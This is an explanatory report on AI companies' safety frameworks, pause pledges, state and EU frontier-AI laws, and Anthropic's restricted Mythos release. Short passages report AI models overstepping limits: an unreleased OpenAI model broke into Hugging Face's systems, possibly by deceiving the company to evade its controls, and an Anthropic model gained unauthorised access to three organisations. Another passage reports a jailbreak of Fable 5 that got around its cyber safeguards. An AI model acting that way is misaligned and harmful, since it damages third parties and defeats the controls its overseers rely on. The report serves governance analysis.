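Whether these pledges would bind anyone depends on their wording. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scores all twelve documents against 65 weighted criteria. The team works at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management. They adapted the criteria from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, following an earlier proposal by co-author Siméon Campos and others. For each company and criterion, they published a score, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

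Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best score on every criterion would get 54%, which Stelling and colleagues call the peer ceiling. For example, Anthropic scored 75% for having an executive responsible for risk. Three other companies scored 25% and the remaining eight scored zero, although they could copy Anthropic's arrangement.

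The peer ceiling separates good practices that a company has failed to adopt from those that no company has yet put in its framework. The middle column of the table shows the distance from the median to the peer ceiling, and the last column shows the distance from the peer ceiling to a full score.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Some company does it, but the median company does not | No company does it |
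|---|---|---|---|
| Governance (who decides and who checks) | 20% | 55 points | 25 points |
| Treatment (safeguards and monitoring) | 21% | 33 points | 46 points |
| Identification of risks | 16% | 31 points | 53 points |
| Analysis and evaluation of risks | 17% | 22 points | 61 points |
| Whole framework | 18% | 36 points | 46 points |

Companies can therefore copy most of the governance they lack. Stelling and colleagues suggest that they can borrow it from other industries, while analyzing AI risks may need methods that researchers are still developing. For safeguards against losing control of a model, for example, companies mostly describe research they intend to do.

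Some items in the last column are not scientific problems, though. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, and most used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them. A company could set a numerical limit even if it could not yet measure precisely whether its models met it. A number would make it easier for outsiders to see if the company later weakened its limit, which also gives the company a reason not to set one.

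Stelling and colleagues found that companies' safety frameworks leave them discretion at the most important points. Most companies write that they "may consider" steps such as pausing development, and they often do not say who makes the final decision. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit. Some had weakened their commitments in later versions without explaining why.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge limits to their evaluation. They scored what companies had written, so a careful company with a short document would do badly. Their criteria check for the presence of a commitment more than its quality, and the scoring involves judgement. But a framework is supposed to let outsiders predict what a company will do, and for that purpose the wording matters most. The low scores suggest a good deal of hollow adoption, in which companies publish a framework but leave out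 much of what would make it binding.

### Anthropic gives up its pause pledge

Anthropic's framework had the strongest reputation, partly because the company had described it as a public promise not to train or deploy models capable of causing a catastrophe without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, no longer contains that promise.

The main reason given in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) against a pause pledge by a single firm is a collective action problem, specifically a prisoner's dilemma. The danger to the world depends on what all developers do, so if one paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The company that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research on leading models.

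Anthropic gave further reasons in its post. It had expected a model crossing a threshold to persuade other companies and governments to act, but the ambiguous test results made a weak case. It said the American government had turned towards competitiveness and economic growth, and that one company might be unable to reach the higher safety levels alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that security against the most capable states' top-priority operations is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

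Williams and Freund report Anthropic's argument that the old policy also gave it an incentive to conclude that no model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one would trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. Any company that evaluates its own models has this incentive to deceive itself, and stricter pledges make it stronger.

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 against chemical and biological weapons. Security against theft by states, which it had planned to provide on its own, is now a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap with goals it calls public but not binding, and reported in April 2026 that it had met two of them.

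Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report on its released models and on any internal model that poses significant extra risk. In it, the company must explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks, and must admit when the risk is high, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous. Outside review is required only if the report both covers a model that could roughly double the pace of AI progress and omits information that a safety researcher would need. In April, version 3.2 also let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, request such reviews and approve the reviewers.

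Readers of version 3.0 asked whether Anthropic could still pause. Version 3.1 clarified that the company remains free to do so whenever it sees fit. Any company has that freedom, so the clarification did not restore the pledge.

### An honest retreat or a broken promise

Williams and Freund, whose analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) represents their own views, reacted negatively at first but became more favourable. They point out that the old pledge was always conditional. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. A footnote in the second version widened this exception to cover any competitor about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

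In their view, Anthropic had three options. It could keep the pledge and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the pledge and use the exception, which would tempt it to argue that its own models added little risk. The third option, which they prefer, was to drop the pledge, explain why and publish more information. They also credit Anthropic with keeping all its existing safeguards and promising to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if they were better and it could introduce them at similar cost.

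Critics' strongest objection is that the pledge discouraged Anthropic from releasing an unsafe model, because breaking it would have attracted scrutiny and perhaps regulation. An actual pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and might have pushed others to act. If Anthropic instead called the risk unacceptable in a Risk Report and then justified a release, the effect would be much smaller. In its argument, Anthropic treats a pause mainly as falling behind competitors and gives little weight to its value as evidence. That value is hard to estimate because no company had tried a long pause.

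Williams and Freund also think Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum spending on the goals in its roadmap or board approval before releasing very capable models. Neither would have weakened its competitive position much. They also argue that if the problem is collective action, the company should campaign harder for regulation than it does. The new reports still rely on Anthropic to set its goals, judge its progress and choose what to leave out.

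Other critics doubt that only honesty was at stake. The Midas Project, which tracks changes to companies' safety policies, describes a pattern in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* in which commitments "seem to give way" when they conflict with shipping a model. Many people had understood Anthropic's pledge as binding, and Williams and Freund note that the company did not correct them. Anthropic had gained trust from a promise it considered conditional, so readers have some reason to discount its new promises too.

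### The Summer 2026 AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from AI, published its fourth AI Safety Index in July 2026. The institute collected evidence on nine companies until June 3, using public documents and a survey that five of them answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Each expert graded only the areas they knew well and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each area, then averaged the area grades for each company.

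| Company | Overall grade | Grade for safety frameworks | Has a published framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | C- | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | No |
| xAI | F | D | Yes |
| DeepSeek | F | F | No |
| Mistral | F | F | No |

The institute reported that four companies had "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally. Anthropic had made its pledge depend on competitors. OpenAI's updated framework allowed it to adjust its requirements in response to competitors' behaviour. Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and Meta had also retreated from its pledge. These four were among the six companies that, in METR's comparison, had conditions for halting both release and development. The index did not cover the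 other two, Microsoft and G42.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its reviewers share this concern. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open-weight developers, whose customers can add the safety controls they need. The grades are open to such objections because a different panel might weigh the evidence differently and the institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential. The finding about pause pledges depends less on the panel's outlook. Anthropic's own documents confirm it for Anthropic, but for the other three companies it relies on the reviewers' reading of the policies.

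One reviewer said that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The order of events only partly supports this. In December 2025, two months before Anthropic's change, OpenAI was already on the second version of its framework and Google DeepMind on the third. If the claim refers to those versions, Anthropic's example cannot explain them. All of these companies faced the same competition, and each could have reached the same conclusion independently because of it.

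### A model reaches OpenAI's highest threshold

In August 2026, OpenAI found that its upcoming Astra model might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks in its framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company paused about two weeks of training meant to prepare models for release and put its largest training run on hold. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that the model did meet the threshold. With the right tools, Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. It was the first model OpenAI had placed at this level, and the framework required stronger safeguards for it.

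This is the best evidence so far that a framework can affect a company's decisions when following it is expensive. OpenAI's new monitoring alone adds about 20% to the computing power needed for the monitored work, and the company made it mandatory for certain training of its most capable models.

The same events exposed a weakness in the design. During testing, one of OpenAI's unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. OpenAI was not running the monitoring on that model because, its chief scientist explained, the company had underestimated what the model could do. Under a framework, a company applies safeguards after a test shows that they are necessary, so a company that misjudges a model may leave them off when they are most needed.

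OpenAI also announced that it would rewrite the framework, most of which dated from December 2023, because it no longer suited the systems the company was building. This reason may well be true, but a company that rewrites its rules just as a model reaches the highest threshold needs to show that it is not relaxing them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a *Financial Times* report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team behind the framework, which OpenAI denies.

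### Ten firms and a summit

Whether a company keeps a costly promise depends partly on how many others do the same. The sociologist Mark Granovetter described this kind of dependence in 1978 with a simple model. Each party has an adoption threshold, which is the number of others that must act before it will. (These thresholds have nothing to do with the capability thresholds in safety frameworks.)

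Suppose each of ten hypothetical firms adopts a practice once a certain number of others have, and these thresholds run from 0 to 9. The firm with threshold 0 adopts by itself. The firm with threshold 1 sees one adopter and follows, which satisfies the firm with threshold 2, and so on until all ten have adopted.

If the 1 becomes a 2, the thresholds are 0, 2, 2, 3 and so on up to 9. The first firm still adopts, but every other firm is waiting for at least two adopters, so adoption stops at one. The average threshold rises only from 4.5 to 4.6. An observer who saw one adopter in this industry and ten in the other might wrongly conclude that the firms had very different attitudes to safety.

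Suppose the two firms with threshold 2 join the first firm on the same day. Each then has the two other adopters it wanted. With three adopters, the firm with threshold 3 follows, then the firm with threshold 4, and so on until all ten have adopted. One of the pair could also have started this by going first, but it would have had to act with only one other adopter and trust the second firm in the pair to follow.

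A summit can provide that shared start date. Attendees need to be persuaded only that enough others will start at the same time, not that the practice is worthwhile. The Seoul summit may have worked this way for some companies, since the number of frameworks roughly quadrupled between August 2024 and March 2025, but companies could also have been copying Anthropic or preparing for regulation.

A summit cannot lower any firm's threshold. If the last seven firms in the example each waited for all nine others, the joint move would end with three adopters. A firm that does better by holding out, no matter what its rivals do, will never adopt voluntarily. Only a change in the rules would make it adopt, such as the laws that now require frameworks in some places. A summit also has little influence over companies that don't attend.

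Companies can sign a safety commitment without adopting it. Eight of the twenty companies that signed the Seoul commitments never published a full framework. A firm that waits to see what its competitors do will not change its practices because they signed. The same applies to the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for responsible AI development. According to LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia accepted them in December 2026.

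The process can also run backwards. If all ten of the original firms have adopted the practice and the firm with threshold 0 gives it up, each remaining firm has only eight other adopters, so the firm with threshold 9 quits too. The rest then have seven, so the firm with threshold 8 quits, and so on until none remain. If the firm with threshold 9 had quit first, the other nine would have stayed. On this model, a retreat by a pioneer does more damage than a retreat by a reluctant follower, which is a good reason to worry about Anthropic's decision even if it did not cause the changes at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

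### Pledges that depend on competitors

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy contains promises that resemble adoption thresholds. Anthropic will delay its own work as needed to match its competitors if it has strong evidence that all those with highly capable models, or close to having them, can show that they have contained the risk of catastrophe. It will also delay as needed if it is clearly alone in the lead, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Neither promise applies in the common case between these two, where several companies are close together and at least one is careless.

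A company with such a pledge would pause only if all its relevant competitors did, which is the highest possible threshold. If every developer adopted the same condition, a general pause would be stable once it began, but no one would start it, and a single holdout would free all the others to continue.

Williams and Freund observe that Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not match them, whereas it now starts from weaker ones and will raise them if competitors do. This change in starting point can change the outcome even if companies' preferences stay the same. If two companies would each pause as long as the other did, both have a reason to keep pausing if they start that way, but also to keep racing if they start by racing. The old pledge therefore had some value despite its exception.

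In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind expressed support for a pause. The Future of Life Institute found that these statements all depended on companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping together under terms that outsiders could verify. None of the companies offered to go first or defined what would start or end a pause.

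Verification is a serious obstacle, because a company cannot respond to caution it cannot observe in its competitors. Ajeya Cotra, a writer on AI risk, argued in September that the science of verification was not ready. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) explains that companies do not make standardised claims about risk that others could check, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Companies may therefore be unable to obtain "strong evidence" about every competitor, even if all of them are being careful.

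Companies have nevertheless slowed down alone for short periods. Cotra notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some training to improve safety, and Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Anthropic announced the delay in November. A company's threshold evidently depends on how much it is being asked to give up. It may accept a delay of a few weeks alone but refuse an open-ended pause unless everyone else joins.

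Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also trying to move together. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they plan to launch a standards body by early 2027, without government oversight. In the hypothetical industry, three firms moving together were enough because a fourth was waiting for three others to move. But Anthropic's condition for matching its competitors' restraint covers every developer close to a highly capable model, including any Chinese ones.

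## Laws that require the voluntary practices, 2024–2026

California legislators state in the findings of their 2025 law on frontier AI that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks as a best practice, but that not all of them disclosed enough to protect the public (GovBuddy, *SB 53*, 2025). The New York State Legislature adopted almost the same words. These two states and the European Union have made much of what leading companies did voluntarily a legal duty. Pausing is the main exception. Neither state requires it, and the EU lets each company judge when its risks are too high.

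### The stronger bill that lost

California had tried a more demanding bill in 2024, state senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047. It would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and at least $100 million to train, and some modified versions of them. Developers would have needed a way to shut down a dangerous model completely, including copies and lightly altered versions. The bill would also have placed duties on auditors and on operators of computing clusters, who would have had to identify their customers.

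Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California's AI safety bill, in September 2024 after strong opposition from industry. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because small specialised models might prove just as dangerous. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that experts think even staunch European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome.

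That objection applies equally to SB 53, which also covers only the largest models and which Newsom signed a year later. The burden each bill placed on developers better explains the different outcomes. CSIS found that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York had a shutdown requirement, and concluded that the bills that became law were the modest ones that mirrored industry practice.

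### California's SB 53

SB 53, Scott Wiener's second attempt at a California AI safety law, became law on September 29, 2025 and took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. "Large" developers, those that had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year together with their affiliates, have heavier duties.

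A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of unreleased weights and the dangers of using a model internally. If the company makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

Every frontier developer must also publish a report by the time it releases a new frontier model, stating the model's intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must include summaries of their tests for catastrophic risk and say how much outsiders took part. A system card or model card containing this information is enough, so a company that already published a thorough card had little to add. Large developers also send the state's emergency office confidential summaries of the risks from using their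 models internally, normally every three months.

Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition of an incident is narrow: a loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone, and "catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. When an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026, the most plausible ground for a mandatory report would have been that the model had deceived OpenAI to get around the company's controls, which would count only if it materially raised the risk of a catastrophe.

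The attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation. The law's most important addition to the voluntary system is that a developer commits a violation if it breaks its own framework. However, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) explains that legislators did not prescribe particular standards for a framework's contents. To meet industry objections, they also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. Anthropic supported the bill, while the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed it.

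The law may cover few models. CSIS cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which in May 2026 tracked only three models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. The true number is probably higher, because companies seldom disclose their training compute and Anthropic, which has no model among the three, published a document to comply with the law.

### New York's RAISE Act

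New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), Hochul signed an amendment on March 27, 2026 that brought the act closer to California's law, effective January 1, 2027. As of December 2026, no company has to comply yet.

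The amendment removed a rule that barred large developers from deploying a model if doing so created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* notes that legislators had not fully defined that phrase. CSIS adds that mandatory outside evaluation and whistleblower protection were also dropped between the first and last versions.

The final act covers models and companies of the same size as SB 53 does, and requires the same framework and release reports. It is stricter on incidents, which developers must report within 72 hours, and on repeat offenders, who face penalties of up to $3 million. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, renew it every two years and share the office's costs. A company that fails to file can owe $1,000 a day.

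The new office may matter more than the fines, because it can write rules and consider further reporting requirements without new legislation. A bill by Senator Gounardes in the New York State Senate would also bring in outside verifiers to check whether companies follow their frameworks.

### The EU's AI Act and Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires every provider of a general-purpose model on the European market to keep technical documentation and have a copyright policy, with some exceptions for open-source models. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The threshold for this group is 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American one, and the European Commission's AI Office can add smaller models. CSIS counted about fifteen models between the two thresholds.

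These duties have applied since August 2, 2025, although providers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. The Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

The act describes these duties only broadly, so independent experts wrote a Code of Practice, published in July 2025, that sets out how to meet them. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was one of the chairs for its safety chapter. Signing is voluntary and companies can withdraw at any time, but they remain subject to the act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety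 chapter and called other parts "profoundly detrimental to innovation". Meta refused to sign, and neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba is on the list.

Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025), an unofficial online edition, gives the full commitments. Signatories must write a safety framework and send the AI Office a report before putting a model on the market. The report must include why they decided to go ahead, all relevant test results and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each evaluation. Outside evaluators must take part unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or the company cannot find qualified people. The AI Office thus learns more than the American states do, but the public may learn less, because companies need to publish only summaries, and only as necessary.

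The Code also contains the nearest thing to a legal duty to pause. Under Measure 4.2, signatories may proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. Otherwise they must add safeguards and repeat the assessment before proceeding, and withhold or withdraw the model if necessary. Unlike Anthropic's 2026 policy, the measure makes no exception for cases where competitors act recklessly. Each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, but the Code requires measurable levels of capability, a safety margin and a written justification, which the AI Office can question.

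### What the laws copied and left out

| Earlier voluntary practice | EU Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Required, and sent to the AI Office | Required and published | Required and published |
| Model card or system card | Report to the AI Office before release, with a public summary where necessary | Public report by the day of release; a card can serve | Same as California |
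| Red-teaming and other tests | Up-to-date evaluations required; red-teaming is one suggested method | Company describes its own approach and summarises the results | Same as California |
| Outside assessment | Required, with two exceptions | Company states how far outsiders were involved | Same as California |
| Staged release | Suggested as one possible safeguard | Left out | Left out |
| Pause pledge | Company proceeds only if it judges the risks acceptable | Left out, unless a company's own framework contains one | Left out, unless a company's own framework contains one |

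According to CSIS, the rules resemble existing practice because the same companies, academics and campaign groups worked on several texts at once. Bengio had backed SB 1047 before helping to write the Code, and Rishi Bommasani worked on both the Code and the expert report that Newsom commissioned after the veto. Anthropic also published a template transparency law for legislators to use.

In the terms of transition studies, legislators changed the rules for the whole industry, but they chose rules the leading firms had already adapted to. That made the laws easier to pass. It also gave a firm such as Anthropic a reason to support them, since complying was easier for it than for a competitor with no framework.

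### Holding laggards to the leaders' standard

Supporters of this approach can point to how uneven the voluntary frameworks were. In the scoring by Stelling and colleagues, the median company would have tripled its score by matching the best existing practice on every point. A law could require much more of most companies while including only measures that at least one company had already taken. The Code comes closer to this than the state laws do. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the Code's safety chapter "goes far beyond current industry practices", although CSIS cites Oxford researchers who found much agreement between the chapter and those practices. These assessments can both be right if most of the measures exist somewhere in the industry but no company has them all.

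SB 53 does less to raise the median because it specifies which subjects a framework must cover but not how good the framework must be. It resembles the chemical industry's Responsible Care in this respect, except that a state can now punish false statements and broken promises. The policy writer Dean Ball considers this openness a strength, arguing that the technology is changing too fast for officials to define the best standards and that technologists should take the lead.

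Critics reply that this lets companies write the standards they are judged by. The Midas Project's main example is Anthropic, which published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 shortly before the law took effect. The framework defined tiers of risk but did not commit Anthropic to particular safeguards for them. Anthropic kept its more detailed commitments in its voluntary policy, where the Midas Project considers them unenforceable. Because SB 53 penalises companies for breaking commitments but not for declining to make them, companies have a reason to promise less.

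Even a written promise may be hard to enforce. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex and rated it "High" for cyberattack capability. OpenAI's framework seemed to require that models with this rating have safeguards against acting on their own aims. The company said the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. Two outside commentators thought the wording was clear. That same month, Google released an updated version of Gemini 3 that more than doubled an earlier model's score on a reasoning benchmark. Google at first pointed to tests of the earlier model, then later added that it had run further safety tests before launch.

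The American penalties are also small. In the hypothetical case from the first section, a developer skipped a $10 million test because it would have saved only $5 million. The expected fine for skipping the test would have to exceed the $5 million difference to make the test worth running. California limits fines to $1 million per violation, so the company would have to commit more than five violations to face a fine that large. A European fine for a company with $20 billion in turnover could reach $600 million, and a 1% chance of that fine would be enough. These figures exclude legal costs and bad publicity, which may worry a company more than a small fine.

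A law could also freeze a weak version of a practice. This seems most likely in California, where officials can recommend new definitions but only the legislature can change the ten subjects. New York's office can add reporting rules, and the EU must review its Code at least every two years. The Midas Project would rather copy financial accounting, in which an expert body writes the standards and a regulator supervises it. It also cites a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark for governments to set the required outcomes and license private bodies to work out how to test for them.

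### Enforcement up to December 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia.

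In October, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, disclosed that the AI Office had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, links the questions to the Hugging Face break-in and to an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three organisations. The two companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient. Constantin (2026) notes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the act covers these incidents. The act seems especially hard to apply to the OpenAI case, because it mainly concerns models on the market and the company had not released the model.

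The AI Office has not announced any fine for a general-purpose model. It prefers to start with technical discussions. According to Agence Europe, only 40 of its 140 staff work on AI safety. The lack of fines is not yet a sign of failure. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the Commission's first cases under its law on online platforms also produced no fines in their first year, but platforms began to take compliance more seriously once they saw that the Commission would investigate.

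No penalty under SB 53 is publicly known. xAI launched Grok 4.5 in July 2026 without a system card, which could test the law's requirement that a company publish certain information by the day it releases a new frontier model. The missing card does not prove a violation, because a company can publish the information in another form.

### Federal attempts to override the states

The Trump administration has opposed state AI laws since 2025. Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on them that year but dropped it from the budget bill. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws. According to the Midas Project, the White House proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks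 or independent checks in their place.

No federal law overriding SB 53 or the RAISE Act is known to have passed by early December 2026. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424* (2026), which the site checked in November, still gave January 1, 2027 as the date New York's act would take effect. Even so, the threat of a federal override may have helped keep the state laws modest. CSIS sees them as a possible blueprint for a national law, which would spare companies from following several sets of rules. Such a law would strengthen or weaken the practice depending on whether Congress kept the duty to follow a published framework.

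### Rules before company initiative in China

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect in August 2023, sixteen months before Chinese developers adopted their own safety commitments. The measures required providers whose services could influence public opinion to carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities. A mandatory national standard for labelling AI-generated content followed in September 2025.

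Spreading a practice by law does not depend on a pioneer or on competitors following one, but officials decide which dangers the law addresses. China's early rules dealt mostly with content and its effects on society, and the leading Chinese developers had still not published frameworks for catastrophic risks in the summer of 2026. That may change. ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* that the country's economic planning agency announced on November 3, 2026, that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems.

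### Effects on conduct so far

The laws have changed what companies tell governments. Anthropic wrote a new document for California, and OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face incident under the AI Act, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Signatories of the Code now discuss their risk assessments with the AI Office.

There is much less evidence that the laws have made companies test more carefully or hold back a model. METR's count of companies with frameworks did not grow during 2025 as SB 53 approached. Mistral signed the Code but had not published a framework by summer 2026. It may have sent one privately to the AI Office, or it may not have a model that needs one.

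The best test of the law's effect would be to compare a company with its own history. If xAI, which has often published its documentation late or not at all, published it on time for several releases in a row, the law would be a likely reason. If a signatory postponed a launch because a model failed its criteria under Measure 4.2, that would be stronger evidence, though the public might never hear of it. A successful lawsuit against a company for violating its framework would show that the promises are enforceable. California must publish its first report on safety incidents from January 1, 2027, but only in anonymous and combined form, so it will not show which companies reported them.

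## Restricted release under government pressure, 2026

No American state law requires staged release, and the EU's Code of Practice only suggests it. After GPT-2, most developers preferred to test a model, add safeguards and launch it. In April 2026, Anthropic kept a finished model from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. By the end of June, the US government had forced two later Anthropic models off the market, and OpenAI had agreed to launch its newest models to only about 20 companies.

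### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Claude Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model that can find unknown flaws in widely used software and write working attacks on them, sometimes with no human help. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, could find such flaws but rarely exploit them. It produced two working attacks in several hundred attempts on the Firefox browser. According to The Decoder, Mythos Preview produced 181 when Anthropic repeated the experiment.

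Anthropic announced on April 7 that it would offer the model only for defensive work, in a programme described in *Project Glasswing* (2026). The partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and Fortune (2026) reported that roughly 40 more organisations that build or maintain critical software would get access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It expected other developers, some of them less careful, to build models with similar abilities soon, and wanted the makers of important software to fix their products first.

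Most of the evidence came from Anthropic, but outsiders could check some of it. The software developer Simon Willison looked up one reported flaw in the operating system OpenBSD and found a recent fix in code written 27 years earlier. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026) conceded that calling a model too dangerous to release is a good way to create excitement about it, but thought the caution was justified this time. Willison also quoted maintainers of Linux and of the data-transfer tool curl, who said that AI-written reports of flaws had recently gone from mostly worthless to often very good. They were describing AI tools in general, so their comments are better evidence of that improvement than of any claim about Mythos.

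By May 22, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The Hacker News (2026) reported that 6,202 of these affected more than 1,000 open-source projects. A flaw remains dangerous until the maker repairs it and users install the repair. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reported that checking, reporting and repairing flaws had become the slow part of the work. The number of flaws found therefore overstates how much safer the software had become.

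On June 2 Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. It estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) also said that hundreds of thousands of organisations would probably need such tools, and that the company knew of no developer whose safeguards were yet strong and precise enough for a general release.

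### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

One week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It shares an underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which went only to a small number of Glasswing partners and has fewer safeguards. Because Anthropic had not found a precise way to separate attackers from defenders, it had set Fable 5's filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, and users complained.

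On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what companies may supply to foreigners, to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model. Kahn (2026) reported that the order also covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived by letter at 5:21 p.m. and did not specify the danger.

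The government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner. The researchers had phrased requests so that Fable 5 identified several software flaws despite its safeguards, and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same flaws, and every model tested could write the same exploit code. If these tests are right, the report exposed a gap in Fable 5's safeguards but gave attackers nothing they could not get elsewhere. The detailed account of the tests comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in the result.

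The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter that, by Anthropic's count, stopped the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked ordinary programming work more often. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, considered both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

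In the six red-teaming exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied, no finding led a company to withhold its model. In this case, a finding by outsiders led to a model's removal from the market, but only because a government acted on it. This may be the start of reconfiguration, in which testing changes who decides whether to release a model.

Neither side had an agreed way to judge how serious the finding was. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak (a technique for getting past a model's safeguards) on four questions:

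- How much does it add to what existing tools can do?
- How many kinds of attack does it help with?
- How much effort does it take to turn into a real attack?
- How easily can someone discover it?

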